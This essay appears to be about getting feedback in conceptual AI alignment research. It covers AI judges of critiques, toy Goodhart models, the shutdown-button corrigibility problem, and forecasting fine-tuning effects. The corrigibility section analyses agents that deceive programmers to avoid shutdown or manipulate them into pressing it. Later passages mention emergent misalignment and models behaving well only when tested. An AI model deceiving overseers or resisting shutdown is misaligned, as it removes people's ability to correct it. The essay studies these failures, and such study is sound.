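Christiano doesn't expect to ever have a proof that a method is safe. At best, he hopes for convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story". In the comments he suggested that after a long and fruitless search, researchers could also ask why failures have come to seem impossible and try to write down an argument that there can't be any. This helps with the asymmetry because critics can attack the argument's premises, while a failed search alone gives them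 no premises to attack.

Other remedies try to make critics more independent. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), experts rated written critiques of philosophical and alignment arguments, scoring each critique before seeing anyone else's ratings. When they met to discuss a sample, they were told to change a rating only for a reason to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed.

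A learner can easily copy this by asking three readers for written comments before they talk to each other. This prevents the first confident reader from deciding what the others notice. It doesn't expose assumptions the readers already shared, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have given different results. To find those assumptions, a learner needs an outside critic, although an outsider will also raise more objections that insiders answered long ago.

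Christiano's preference for strange scenarios may also help a little. An AI that reasons only about atoms is unrealistic, but imagining one forces the players to ask which parts of their argument depended on AI systems thinking in familiar ways. This reduces a blind spot but doesn't remove it, because the same players are still choosing the scenarios.

### Learning to please the critic

A learner who revises a draft until critics stop objecting will get better at preventing objections. The learner can do this by improving the idea, but also by making the claim too vague to argue against or by adopting the critic's own assumptions, which the critic is unlikely to attack. All three feel like progress to the learner.

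In builder-breaker, when the breaker can't defeat a proposal, the builder must make it more specific, so a vague proposal gets no credit. The game also partly protects the learner from the critic's preferences, because the breaker has to present a case that the builder can dispute. A mentor who says only that an idea seems unpromising gives the learner nothing to examine, and the learner will be tempted to work out what the mentor likes.

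Even an experienced researcher can respond to criticism by claiming less. Two readers of *My research methodology* objected to a passage that called serious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange kind of failure. One thought it would lead newcomers to believe that the danger arises only when programmers do something unusual. Christiano wrote that he still felt fine about what he had said, but had changed the passage because two people found it confusing. He hoped the new wording was clearer, but said it had somewhat less content. Learners who record, as Christiano did, whether they made a change to be understood or because they changed their minds could see after a year how often they had given up a claim without hearing a reason to.

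Critics are also more helpful if they can judge an argument separately from its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues think this is generally possible. For example, a critic can see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness misses a version of utilitarianism limited to finite cases, without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. In their test, raters agreed closely about the strength of one critique although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. The separation has limits, especially when an argument consists of an imagined example meant to provoke an intuition. The raters tried to allow for what other people would find intuitive, but admitted that their own intuitions affected their ratings. A learner can test whether a mentor can separate the two by presenting a good argument for a view the mentor rejects.

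### How well language models judge arguments

A student with no mentor can get criticism from a language model at any hour, and can repeatedly ask it to look for ways a proposal could fail. Whether this helps depends on how well such models distinguish good objections from bad ones.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests to measure this kind of ability. The first, LMCA, makes up 60% of the index and uses an expanded version of the rated critiques. A model rates each critique, and according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The second test makes up 20% and checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The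 remaining 20% comes from multiple-choice questions in decision theory, about situations such as dealing with a near-copy of oneself.

A score of 0 on the index means random guessing. The best achievable score is about 91 rather than 100, because experts don't fully agree with each other. Based on their level of agreement, the researchers estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 on LMCA. With perfect scores on the other two tests, that judge's index score would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. As of 10 August 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen fairly steadily since late 2024, and the researchers update their leaderboard as new models appear, so this record may soon be beaten.

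Part of the index measures things other than the quality of advice, so the score of 73.6 doesn't mean that 73.6% of a model's advice is good. One model already answers 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly, while the best models remain well short of the ceiling on the other two tests. More importantly, the index measures how well models judge objections that are already written. A student who asks what is wrong with a draft needs the model to find objections, which the index doesn't yet cover. The researchers hope to add a test of this, in which one model writes a new objection and another rates it after seeing rated examples.

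The student also can't assume that the strongest general model is the best critic. Three models in the index are their companies' best on many other benchmarks but were not on this one.

A plausible judge can rate a bad critique highly. For example, one text in the collection is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9 and called it a devastating criticism. A better critique is that the second premise is already a moral claim, because it implies that Aunt Dahlia's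 beliefs about what people ought to do are true. The experts rated that critique between 0.95 and 1.

Opus 4 explained its rating at length, with a paragraph for each criterion. A student who hadn't already seen the mistake could easily have taken the length for care. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that showing a model worked examples first could make it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

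### When the judge rewards worthless criticism

Researchers have also tried to train a better judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) reports the results of training Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small language model, on a few hundred of the expert ratings. In each of five trials, which divided the material differently, the trained model ranked unfamiliar critiques more accurately than the untrained one. It closed about half the gap between the untrained model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

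Most of the improvement came from worthless critiques, meaning those that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The table gives the results from one of the five trials.

| Worthless critiques | Number | Untrained model's average rating | Untrained model rated 0.9 or more | Trained model rated 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

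Suppose a student asks a model for twenty objections to a draft, of which six are good and fourteen are worthless, and has the untrained judge score them. If the judge gives 0.9 or more to two thirds of the good objections (an invented figure) and to 29% of the worthless ones, the student sees eight high scores, four of them for worthless objections. The student might then spend a week fixing a flaw that doesn't exist, or learn to value the wrong sort of objection. The second mistake is worse because it will affect how the student criticises everything else.

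With the trained judge, all the top marks in this example would go to good objections. Training didn't just lower every rating by the same amount, because that would have left the ranking as bad as before. But finding no worthless critiques rated 0.9 or more in a sample of 58 doesn't mean there are none. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty. The result also covers only ratings of 0.9 or more, so a worthless critique might still have received a fairly high rating, such as 0.7.

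The untrained model may have been more generous to machine-written critiques because they sound fluent and confident. Another possible reason is that AI judges helped choose the machine-written critiques in the collection, so it probably contains a disproportionate number that fool AI judges. If so, 29% overstates how often a student would meet the problem. The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't merely memorised phrases, though it might still rely on cues that survive rewording. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, but much better in a follow-up with longer training.

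The researchers would like to use such judges to train other models to reason better, but they expect those models to find ways to get high ratings without reasoning better. A student who revises every draft until an AI judge approves is doing the same thing more slowly. The safest use of a model is probably to ask it for specific objections, ignore its ratings, and check each objection by hand.

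### Agreement with experts and agreement with the truth

Even a perfect score on LMCA would mean only that a model rates critiques as these experts do. One of them, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the 2026 collection, and for many she was the only rater. The experts deliberately rated the quality of an argument regardless of whether its conclusion is true. This is sensible when nobody knows the truth, but it means that a student who learns to satisfy a model judge has learned what a small group of careful people considers a good objection.

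The estimated ceiling doesn't solve this problem because it is based on how closely the experts agree, which accounts for their noise but not for any bias they share. If they all undervalued some kind of argument, a model that did the same would score higher than one that didn't. For example, a model that perfectly reproduced how physicists in 1880 rated objections to the aether would have been no closer to relativity.

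Expert agreement still has some value. Anyone can see the mistake about Aunt Dahlia's belief once it has been explained, and learning to avoid such mistakes must be an improvement. The ratings deserve less trust on questions that depend on intuition or disputed background. According to one text in the collection, choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally like deafening a newborn. One critique of this argument is that only the newborn has been made worse off. The raters had to decide how much weight to give the critique's immediate appeal and how much to give the well-known objections to the moral theory behind it, and they didn't always agree.

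None of this work tested whether learners who receive criticism, from people or from machines, improve more at conceptual research than learners who don't. Christiano and colleagues used builder-breaker to look for a solution, and the studies of AI judges evaluated the judges. The Princeton philosophy seminar comes closer, but it didn't isolate the effect of the comments.

A fair trial of criticism would need a comparison group who spent the same time rereading their own work, because rereading alone may account for some of the improvement. In the rating project, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings on the sample that several experts discussed, with the best AI judges' opinions in front of her. Her average distance from the group's final ratings, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 0.123 to 0.077, but her impression was that looking again had helped much more than the AI opinions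 had. She was only one rater, and she had helped to form the final ratings. The trial could use the vault proposals, with newcomers trying to break each one and then comparing their attempts with the published counterexamples.

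## Toy formalisation as a substitute for feedback

Learners who have no one to critique their ideas can still test them with toy formalisation. They replace an informal claim with a mathematical model small enough to work through on a page or two, then derive its consequences, which don't depend on whether anyone finds the idea appealing.

Formalising an idea tests only part of it, though. Mathematics can show that a conclusion follows from a model's assumptions (validity), but not that the model captures what the learner originally meant (faithfulness), as Carlsmith noted of definitions. Cooper and colleagues count whether a formal definition faithfully represents an intuitive concept as a conceptual question, but not whether a set of axioms for voting rules contradicts itself.

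### Selecting harder on an imperfect measure

Goodhart's law, which alignment researchers often cite, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A learner might take this to mean that selecting harder on an imperfect measure always lowers true value. On this reading, a company that generated a million plans and kept the one with the best safety score would do worse than a company that generated ten. This interpretation is hard to refute in prose, because every story about someone gaming a metric seems to support it.

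To formalise it, let each plan have a true value *V* and a score *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is the error. The simplest assumptions are that *V* and *X* are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. The expected true value is then a straight-line function of the score. Its slope is the covariance of *V* and *U* divided by the variance of *U*. Independent error adds nothing to the covariance, which is therefore just the variance of *V*, so

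E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)).

If the two variances are equal, the slope is one half, so a score of 4 implies an expected true value of 2, and a score of 8 implies 4. Even if the error has nine times the variance of the true value, a score of 4 implies an expected true value of 0.4, and higher scores imply higher expected values. The claim contained the word "always", so this one model refutes it, perhaps ten minutes after the learner wrote the claim down.

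The claim may have seemed true because disappointment grows with selection even though the plans get better. In the model, a score of 4 overstates the true value by 2, and a score of 8 overstates it by 4. The score also becomes a poor guide to differences among the best plans. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with normal error the correlation between measure and goal falls slowly to zero as selection gets stricter. If both variances are 1, the correlation is 0.71 among all plans but below 0.15 among those scoring above 10. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because true value keeps rising.

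### When large errors are more common

Very large errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution but only rare under a heavy-tailed one. The table compares normal error with a heavy-tailed error whose density is 2/[π(1 + *x*²)²], both with mean 0 and variance 1. The true value is distributed as before, with variance 1. The heavy-tailed column comes from numerical integration.

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
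|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed error, moderate selection works as well as before, but beyond a score of about 3, the expected true value falls as the score rises. A score of 20 requires an enormous true value, an enormous error or some combination of the two. Enormous true values are so rare here that a single enormous error is by far the most likely explanation, and the plan is probably ordinary.

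This holds well beyond the example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the selection threshold eventually returns the expected true value of the selected candidates to the average across all candidates. If the independent error instead has light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

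The learner now has to say what "lowers" means. Picking a plan with a score of 20 is much worse than picking one with a score of 3, but still slightly better than picking at random. The comparison was left unspecified in the original sentence, and in conversation perhaps nobody would have asked about it.

Independence matters as much as the tails do. Majka and El-Mhamdi let the true value and the error have a covariance *c*. For normal variables the slope becomes

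(Var(*V*) + *c*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*) + 2*c*).

If Var(*V*) = 1, Var(*X*) = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the slope is −0.25. The expected true value at a score of 4 is then −1, so selecting harder is worse than choosing at random. A negative covariance means that worse plans tend to be more overrated, much as the judges who liked familiar ideas overrated the work produced by the worse habit. Majka and El-Mhamdi's theorem about the benign case excludes this possibility by assuming that the true value varies more than the error. They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which hard selection drives true value to its minimum.

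A learner can check published claims in this area too. Kwa and colleagues warn in a footnote that an obvious way to weaken the independence assumption fails. In their example, the true value is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error has mean zero at every true value and has light tails, yet they state that expected true value goes to 0 under hard selection. The limit appears to be 1 instead. Nearly all very high scores come from plans with true values between −1 and 1, and within that range a slightly higher true value makes the required error much more probable, so selection favours plans near the top of the range. Their warning still holds, because expected true value levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit. But a beginner could find the mistake in half an hour and be confident that it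 is one, which is seldom possible with a threat model.

The learner now knows that the claim is false as stated, and that the answer depends on how heavy the error's tails are and on how errors relate to true value. Finding out what real errors look like takes experiments rather than algebra. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The scores looked light-tailed on the whole, which suggests that the errors were too. But earlier experiments had found that optimising too hard for such scores makes answers worse, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

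### The shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper led by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a toy model to test a hope that sounds reasonable in prose. The hope was that people might build a powerful AI system with a shutdown button and design its goals so that it shuts down when somebody presses the button. In the model, the system acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the system acts again.

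"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) lists five requirements for a system with a shutdown button. The system's goals should make it shut down when someone presses the button, give it no reason to prevent a press, and give it no reason to cause one. Any agents it builds should obey shutdown commands too. If nobody presses the button, the system should pursue its ordinary goal.

The obvious design gives the system its ordinary payoff if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed payoff *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system can choose among three first actions.

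| First action | Chance of a press | Ordinary payoff if no press | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behave normally | 50% | 10 | 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Deceive the programmers to avoid a press | 10% | 9 | 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
| Alarm the programmers to get a press | 90% | 9 | 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

If *c* is 5, deception has the highest payoff (8.6, against 7.5 for behaving normally). If *c* is 12, causing alarm has the highest payoff (11.7, against 11). Behaving normally is best only when *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that whenever such manipulative actions exist, a low enough shutdown payoff makes the system prefer to prevent a button press, and a high enough one makes it prefer to cause a press. The second failure is easy to miss in prose because people naturally worry about a machine that tries to stay on. Soares and colleagues point out that a system that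 prefers shutdown might deliberately do harm to get people to press the button.

In this example the designers could set *c* to 10, the most that the ordinary goal offers. But if a new opportunity raised the ordinary payoff to 14, or 13 after deception, deception would again score higher, by 12.7 to 12. The shutdown payoff has to track whatever the system could otherwise get, so that the system is indifferent to the button. Stuart Armstrong, another contributor to the paper, had a technique for this.

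Indifference was also hard to formalise. One version gives the system, after a button press, the reward it would expect given that nobody presses. Suppose a batch of medicine is equally likely to be worth 20 or 0. If presses are unrelated to the batch's quality, the system expects 10. But if it arranges for the programmers to press whenever the batch is bad, then no press implies a good batch, and the system gets 20 whether or not they press. Its expected reward has doubled, but the medicine is no better. Decision theorists call this "managing the news".

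In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, researchers proposed instead setting the compensation to what the system would earn if something forced the button to stay unpressed. This seemed to them to meet every requirement, but they weren't very confident because they had taken a while to notice the news problem in their first version. The medicine example supports their caution, because the system still has an incentive to cause presses. Its compensation is now 10 whatever it arranges, but it can average 15 by getting the button pressed only for bad batches, earning 20 half the time and 10 the other half.

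Soares and colleagues reported that no proposal met all five requirements. They wrote that the failures were enlightening and that they didn't expect anyone to use these methods to attach literal buttons. A learner who works through the paper can see clearly that several plausible designs fail, and why. As with the vault in the builder-breaker game, these results don't show how real AI systems will behave.

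### What later work made of the button

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the negative result, proving that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements across a broad class of environments. The proof holds only for environments with certain features, including an action that permanently replaces the system's rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. Readers have to judge how closely this action resembles a real temptation.

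Others changed an assumption and got a better answer. As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) recounts, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the "off-switch game" in 2017 to show that a system will accept shutdown if it is trying to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that is, because a request to shut down is then evidence that shutting down is best. Later work found that this can fail when the parties have only partial information. Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They imagined a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this case by assuming that the system is already aiming at the right thing. *Corrigibility Transformation* calls getting a system to do that a difficult open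 problem. The two results are compatible, and a reader can see from the assumptions why they differ.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether such models are faithful. He examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley, who assumed six principles about an agent's preferences and choices. These imply that an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. Thorstad accepts the derivation, but notes that his dog will drop something disgusting when asked, even though it would rather eat it. He concludes that what an agent prefers unconditionally can differ from what it prefers given a request.

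Thorstad also restates the problem without a button, in terms of requests to shut down. He drops the requirement that a system not cause its own shutdown, because he doesn't assume it would be bad for a system to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. This changes the verdict on the medicine example, because a system that makes sure people stop production whenever a batch is bad might be doing exactly what they want. The arithmetic is the same, but whether it reveals a fault depends on a requirement chosen in 2015.

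### Proof assistants and AI provers

The doctoral student who gave up on the proof assistant Lean did so because of the translation work, not the proofs. As of 2026, AI systems can do much of that translation and write many of the proofs.

An AI system that writes proofs and a proof checker such as Lean are more useful together than either is alone. When the mathematician Terence Tao tried GPT-4 in 2023, he found that he could no longer spot a hopeless argument by its style, because the model's nonsense read like competent mathematics. He could only expose it by reading line by line, which a beginner is much less able to do. If Lean accepts a proof, the beginner can trust the derivation without trusting the AI system that wrote it.

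Lean can check a proof of a formal statement, but the learner still has to judge whether the statement means what it should. Suppose someone wants to prove that a certain kind of agent never resists shutdown, and defines the agent so that shutting down is the only action available after a request. The theorem is true and the proof takes one line. That example is too short to fool anyone, but an equivalent restriction could easily go unnoticed in forty lines of definitions, especially if an AI system wrote them while looking for something it could prove. A prover also can't determine which error distribution real reward models have, or whether a system should ever encourage its own shutdown.

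A failed search for a proof is also ambiguous, since the claim may be false or just hard to prove. A learner does better to ask for a proof and a counterexample at the same time, and to write down beforehand which one they expect. Working through small cases by hand is probably worthwhile too. A learner who works out the three actions in the button example can see why a payoff of 12 goes wrong, whereas a finished proof alone would show them only that the theorem is true.

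As proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing definitions. A learner who once tested one toy model a month might now test ten, and reliably find out whether each model's conclusions follow from its assumptions. Evidence about whether a model faithfully represents the original problem still comes from argument, and sometimes from experiment, as slowly as before.

### Formalising too soon

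The commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* who thought that early science can mean years of confusion argued that alignment has no precise, agreed definitions of "agency", "optimisation" or "deception". In the commenter's view, working without such definitions is uncomfortable and hard to explain to funders, so people are tempted to substitute the nearest concept that already has a formal definition. They then make steady progress on a different question. The commenter also claimed that most books that founded a field contain almost no mathematics, giving Darwin's and Carnot's as examples.

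The imperfect-measure example shows how this could happen. A person worried about Goodhart's law may fear that AI systems will find strategies nobody imagined. The model reduces this to random error added to a number. Someone could prove theorems about tails for years without returning to the original worry. The button may have had a similar effect. It was a convenience in 2015, yet Thorstad was still arguing in 2026 that the problem should be stated without it. He also argues that concern about shutdown has led to technical solutions that greatly reduce performance.

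The best reply is that people can discard a formalisation once they have learned something from it. The normal model was useful for about ten minutes, and its failure to support the claim led to the questions about tails and independence. Thorstad could say exactly which requirement he was dropping because Soares and colleagues had written it down. With a vague account of "cooperating with shutdown", he would first have had to argue about what it meant. Raemon similarly told the commenter that people need to learn to make fuzzy things concrete without losing what is important about them. But this reply depends on people discarding their models, and someone who has spent two years on a model, or built a reputation on it, may not want to.

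Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds would arrive at the same high-level concepts, shows that too little formality also has costs. When reviewers complained that his arguments lacked precision, he replied that he adds formality only when it is the right kind, and until then gives sketches at the level he thinks he understands. His theorems concerned infinite limits, but real abstraction involves finite systems. The reviewers agreed that polishing mathematics in the wrong setting helps little, but they expected most of the work to lie in the finite case. Wentworth conceded that this case had turned out harder than he expected. Working through a small finite example early on might have revealed the difficulty without committing him to anything.

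A participant in the same discussion had noticed that people who practise with quick feedback usually choose trivial problems, such as simple video games or science puzzles that somebody has already solved. This participant expected that focusing on quickly checkable claims would make it harder to find good new questions. They gave Faraday as a counterexample, but did not know why he was an exception and said they might be missing something.

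Faraday is only weak evidence for toy formalisation, because his checks were experiments and he used very little mathematics. James Clerk Maxwell later put Faraday's ideas about electric and magnetic fields into equations. An experiment can also surprise an investigator with something no one put into it, whereas a toy model contains only what its author assumed. A learner can probably come closest to Faraday's practice by building many small models, changing one assumption at a time, and keeping the original worry written down in ordinary words, so that it is obvious when a model no longer addresses it.

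## Prediction and practice problems as substitutes for feedback

Learners can get external feedback by predicting the result of an experiment before seeing it, or by practising on problems that someone else has already solved. This feedback is clear and sometimes arrives within an hour, but it answers a different question from the one they care about. How much it teaches them about conceptual research depends on how closely the two questions are related.

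### From a claim to a forecast

Suppose a learner believes that training an AI model to do one harmful thing makes it harmful in general. This is too vague to check because it doesn't specify the model, the training or what counts as harmful. To turn it into a forecast, the learner has to fill in these details and add a probability. For example, they might give a 30% chance that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, will give harmful answers to at least 5% of a set of questions unrelated to code.

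Betley, Tan and colleagues ran nearly this experiment in their work on insecure code. On a selected set of open-ended questions, the original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer, while the model fine-tuned on insecure code gave one 20% of the time. They also trained two comparison models, one on secure code written for the same requests, and one on the same insecure code paired with requests that said it was for a computer security class. Neither showed misalignment in the main tests.

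A learner learns more from forecasting all three results than from forecasting only the first, because different theories predict different patterns of results. The theories in this table are simplified and were written with hindsight.

| Theory | Insecure code | Secure code | Insecure code for a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training damages the model | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
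| Insecure code has bad associations | Misaligned | Aligned | Misaligned |
| The model learns to act like a malicious assistant | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| The model learns only a coding habit | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| **What happened** | **Misaligned (20%)** | **Aligned** | **Aligned** |

Before publishing, the team checked whether other researchers would have predicted the results. Owain Evans, the paper's senior author, said in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) that they mixed the real results into a long list of plausible ones and asked researchers how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Evans told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he knew of nobody who had used a conceptual argument to predict the effect.

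Mixing the results into a list was a good precaution because respondents couldn't tell which outcome they were supposed to have foreseen. But Evans calls the survey small, and it measured surprise rather than probability, so it can't show how wrong anyone's forecasts would have been.

The team also found the effect by accident. On the podcast AXRP (2025), Evans said they had been testing whether models can describe their own habits. The model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment surprisingly low, so his colleague Jan Betley tried it on unrelated questions. A learner could have made a hundred forecasts about fine-tuning without thinking of this effect, so forecasting doesn't answer the Darwin objection.

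### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Exaggerating doesn't pay under this rule. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

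*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term, *q*(1 − *q*), comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the forecaster's error, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average. A forecast of 0.9 averages 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill because luck affects it so much. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to a series of unrelated events that each have a 70% chance. By the standard used earlier for habits A and B, it would take about 165 forecasts to show that this person does better than someone who always says 0.5, which is more than three years at one forecast a week.

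A commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* described feedback from forecasting as slow and uninformative but not very noisy, since people seldom dispute what happened. The outcome is usually clear, but a good forecast can still score badly by chance. The commenter suggested writing down the reasoning behind each forecast, so that forecasters can use the outcome to correct their whole chain of thought.

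In the insecure-code example, a learner might have given the main result a probability of 0.7 because narrow training damages models. The forecast would get a good score, 0.09, and the learner might take this as confirmation of the theory. But someone who had written the reason down would notice that training on secure code is just as narrow and that the secure-code model was fine, so the theory was wrong. Writing down reasons turns outcome feedback into a kind of explanatory feedback, although the learner has to supply the explanation and may get it wrong.

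### Whether training improves forecasts

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015 it took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, and the team randomly assigned some of them to a training module that took less than an hour. Among other things, the module taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to review their mistakes. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) reports that this training improved Brier scores, a measure of forecast accuracy, by 6 to 11% over four years.

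An improvement of that size would lower an average score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. This is a modest gain, but a large one for an hour's work. Random assignment also rules out the selection effect that makes the alignment programmes' results hard to interpret.

However, the team randomised instruction but not feedback, so the experiment shows that a short lesson helps people forecast, but not that people learn from seeing their scores. Volunteers who practised more were also more accurate, but they chose how many questions to answer, and the keenest may have been better to begin with. The questions also concerned fairly near events. Threat models involve longer-range predictions, and Tetlock's earlier study of long-range political forecasts, which Kahneman and Klein cite, was much less encouraging.

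### How well researchers predict results in their own field

For the experiment in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid roughly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. They asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work under 15 different incentives, such as extra pay or a donation to charity. The experts' average forecast came close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. An expert's citations, academic rank and field were unrelated to accuracy. The experts' forecasts were closer to the results than non-experts' were, but the experts were no better at ranking the incentives.

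Experts did worse in a study of AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed researchers pairs of published ideas with the same goal, such as two methods of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and asked which idea had won on more benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, including alignment. Each researcher spent about nine minutes on a pair. The majority opinion was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance.

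With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 63%. Wen and colleagues also picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the results, and together these five scored 60.0%. This isn't evidence that some of them had the skill, because if five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with 69% for five coin-tossers.

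Before training, the language model GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time with a paper search. After fine-tuning on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer ones. On the experts' 45 pairs, which seem to have been harder than average, it got 64.4% right, seven more than the experts' majority.

The model's success bears on Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, a valid environment and the chance to learn its cues. If the success is genuine, the descriptions of the ideas contain cues about which will work, so the environment has some validity. The experts may have lacked only the chance to learn those cues from thousands of clear results. Wen and colleagues tested whether the model relied on superficial features such as length or a famous laboratory's name and found little sign of it, though they say they can't rule it out.

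People could practise this way too. At nine minutes a pair, 6,000 pairs would take about 23 forty-hour weeks, and a few hundred would take a week or two. Ideas that used a lot of mathematics but didn't work often misled the experts, and practice might expose biases like this one. The study only measured how well people predict without such practice, so whether they would improve with it is unknown from these results.

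*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports another comparison, in which people and GPT-4o received the same evidence on 100 AI-related advances. People were better at judging which advances were feasible, how they would work and when they would arrive (on timing they scored 0.65, against GPT-4o's 0.54). However, the researchers recruited participants after many of the advances had already happened. They told people to skip any they recognised, but half-remembered news may still have helped. GPT-4o was also an old model by then.

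### Forecasting alignment experiments

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces more than 5,000 questions about experiments like the one with insecure code. Each question is whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will significantly increase a fault such as sycophancy. The forecasters were AI systems, but people could practise on the same questions.

Leading models did poorly when asked directly. One way to measure this is to take a case where the fault increased and a case where it didn't, and see how often the forecaster gave the first a higher probability. A coin-tosser would do so 50% of the time, and these models did so between 48% and 65% of the time. The team then built a forecaster that combines four numbers:

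- how often this fault usually appears after fine-tuning
- how coherently the dataset encourages it
- how broadly the dataset encourages bad behaviour
- how often the model already misbehaved.

This forecaster managed 80%, with a Brier score of 0.134.

How good that Brier score is depends on how hard the questions were. The fault increased in only about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who said 22% every time would score 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17. That is a fairer baseline than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5, which makes the result look too good.

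GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, ranked the cases almost as well (78.5%) when given the same four numbers. But its probabilities were so inaccurate that its Brier score, 0.206, was worse than the score from predicting 22% for every case. A learner could easily rank risks well and still misjudge how large they are, and would discover this only by writing down probabilities and comparing them with how often the events happened.

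### What a forecast leaves out

Chen, Lee and colleagues measured each fault with 200 multiple-choice questions to get clear answers. They also used their forecaster's signals to remove suspicious examples from a real training dataset, and models trained on the rest usually chose fewer misaligned answers. But in open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Someone who practised on these forecasts might likewise become good at predicting a multiple-choice test but learn less about how models behave.

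A threat modeller loses more by turning a claim into a forecast about current models. They might claim that a future AI system could learn to behave well only when it suspects it is being tested, and forecast that one of this year's models will misbehave less often when told it is being tested. If the model shows no difference, the threat modeller can say it wasn't capable enough. If it does, a sceptic can say it was imitating stories about deceptive machines.

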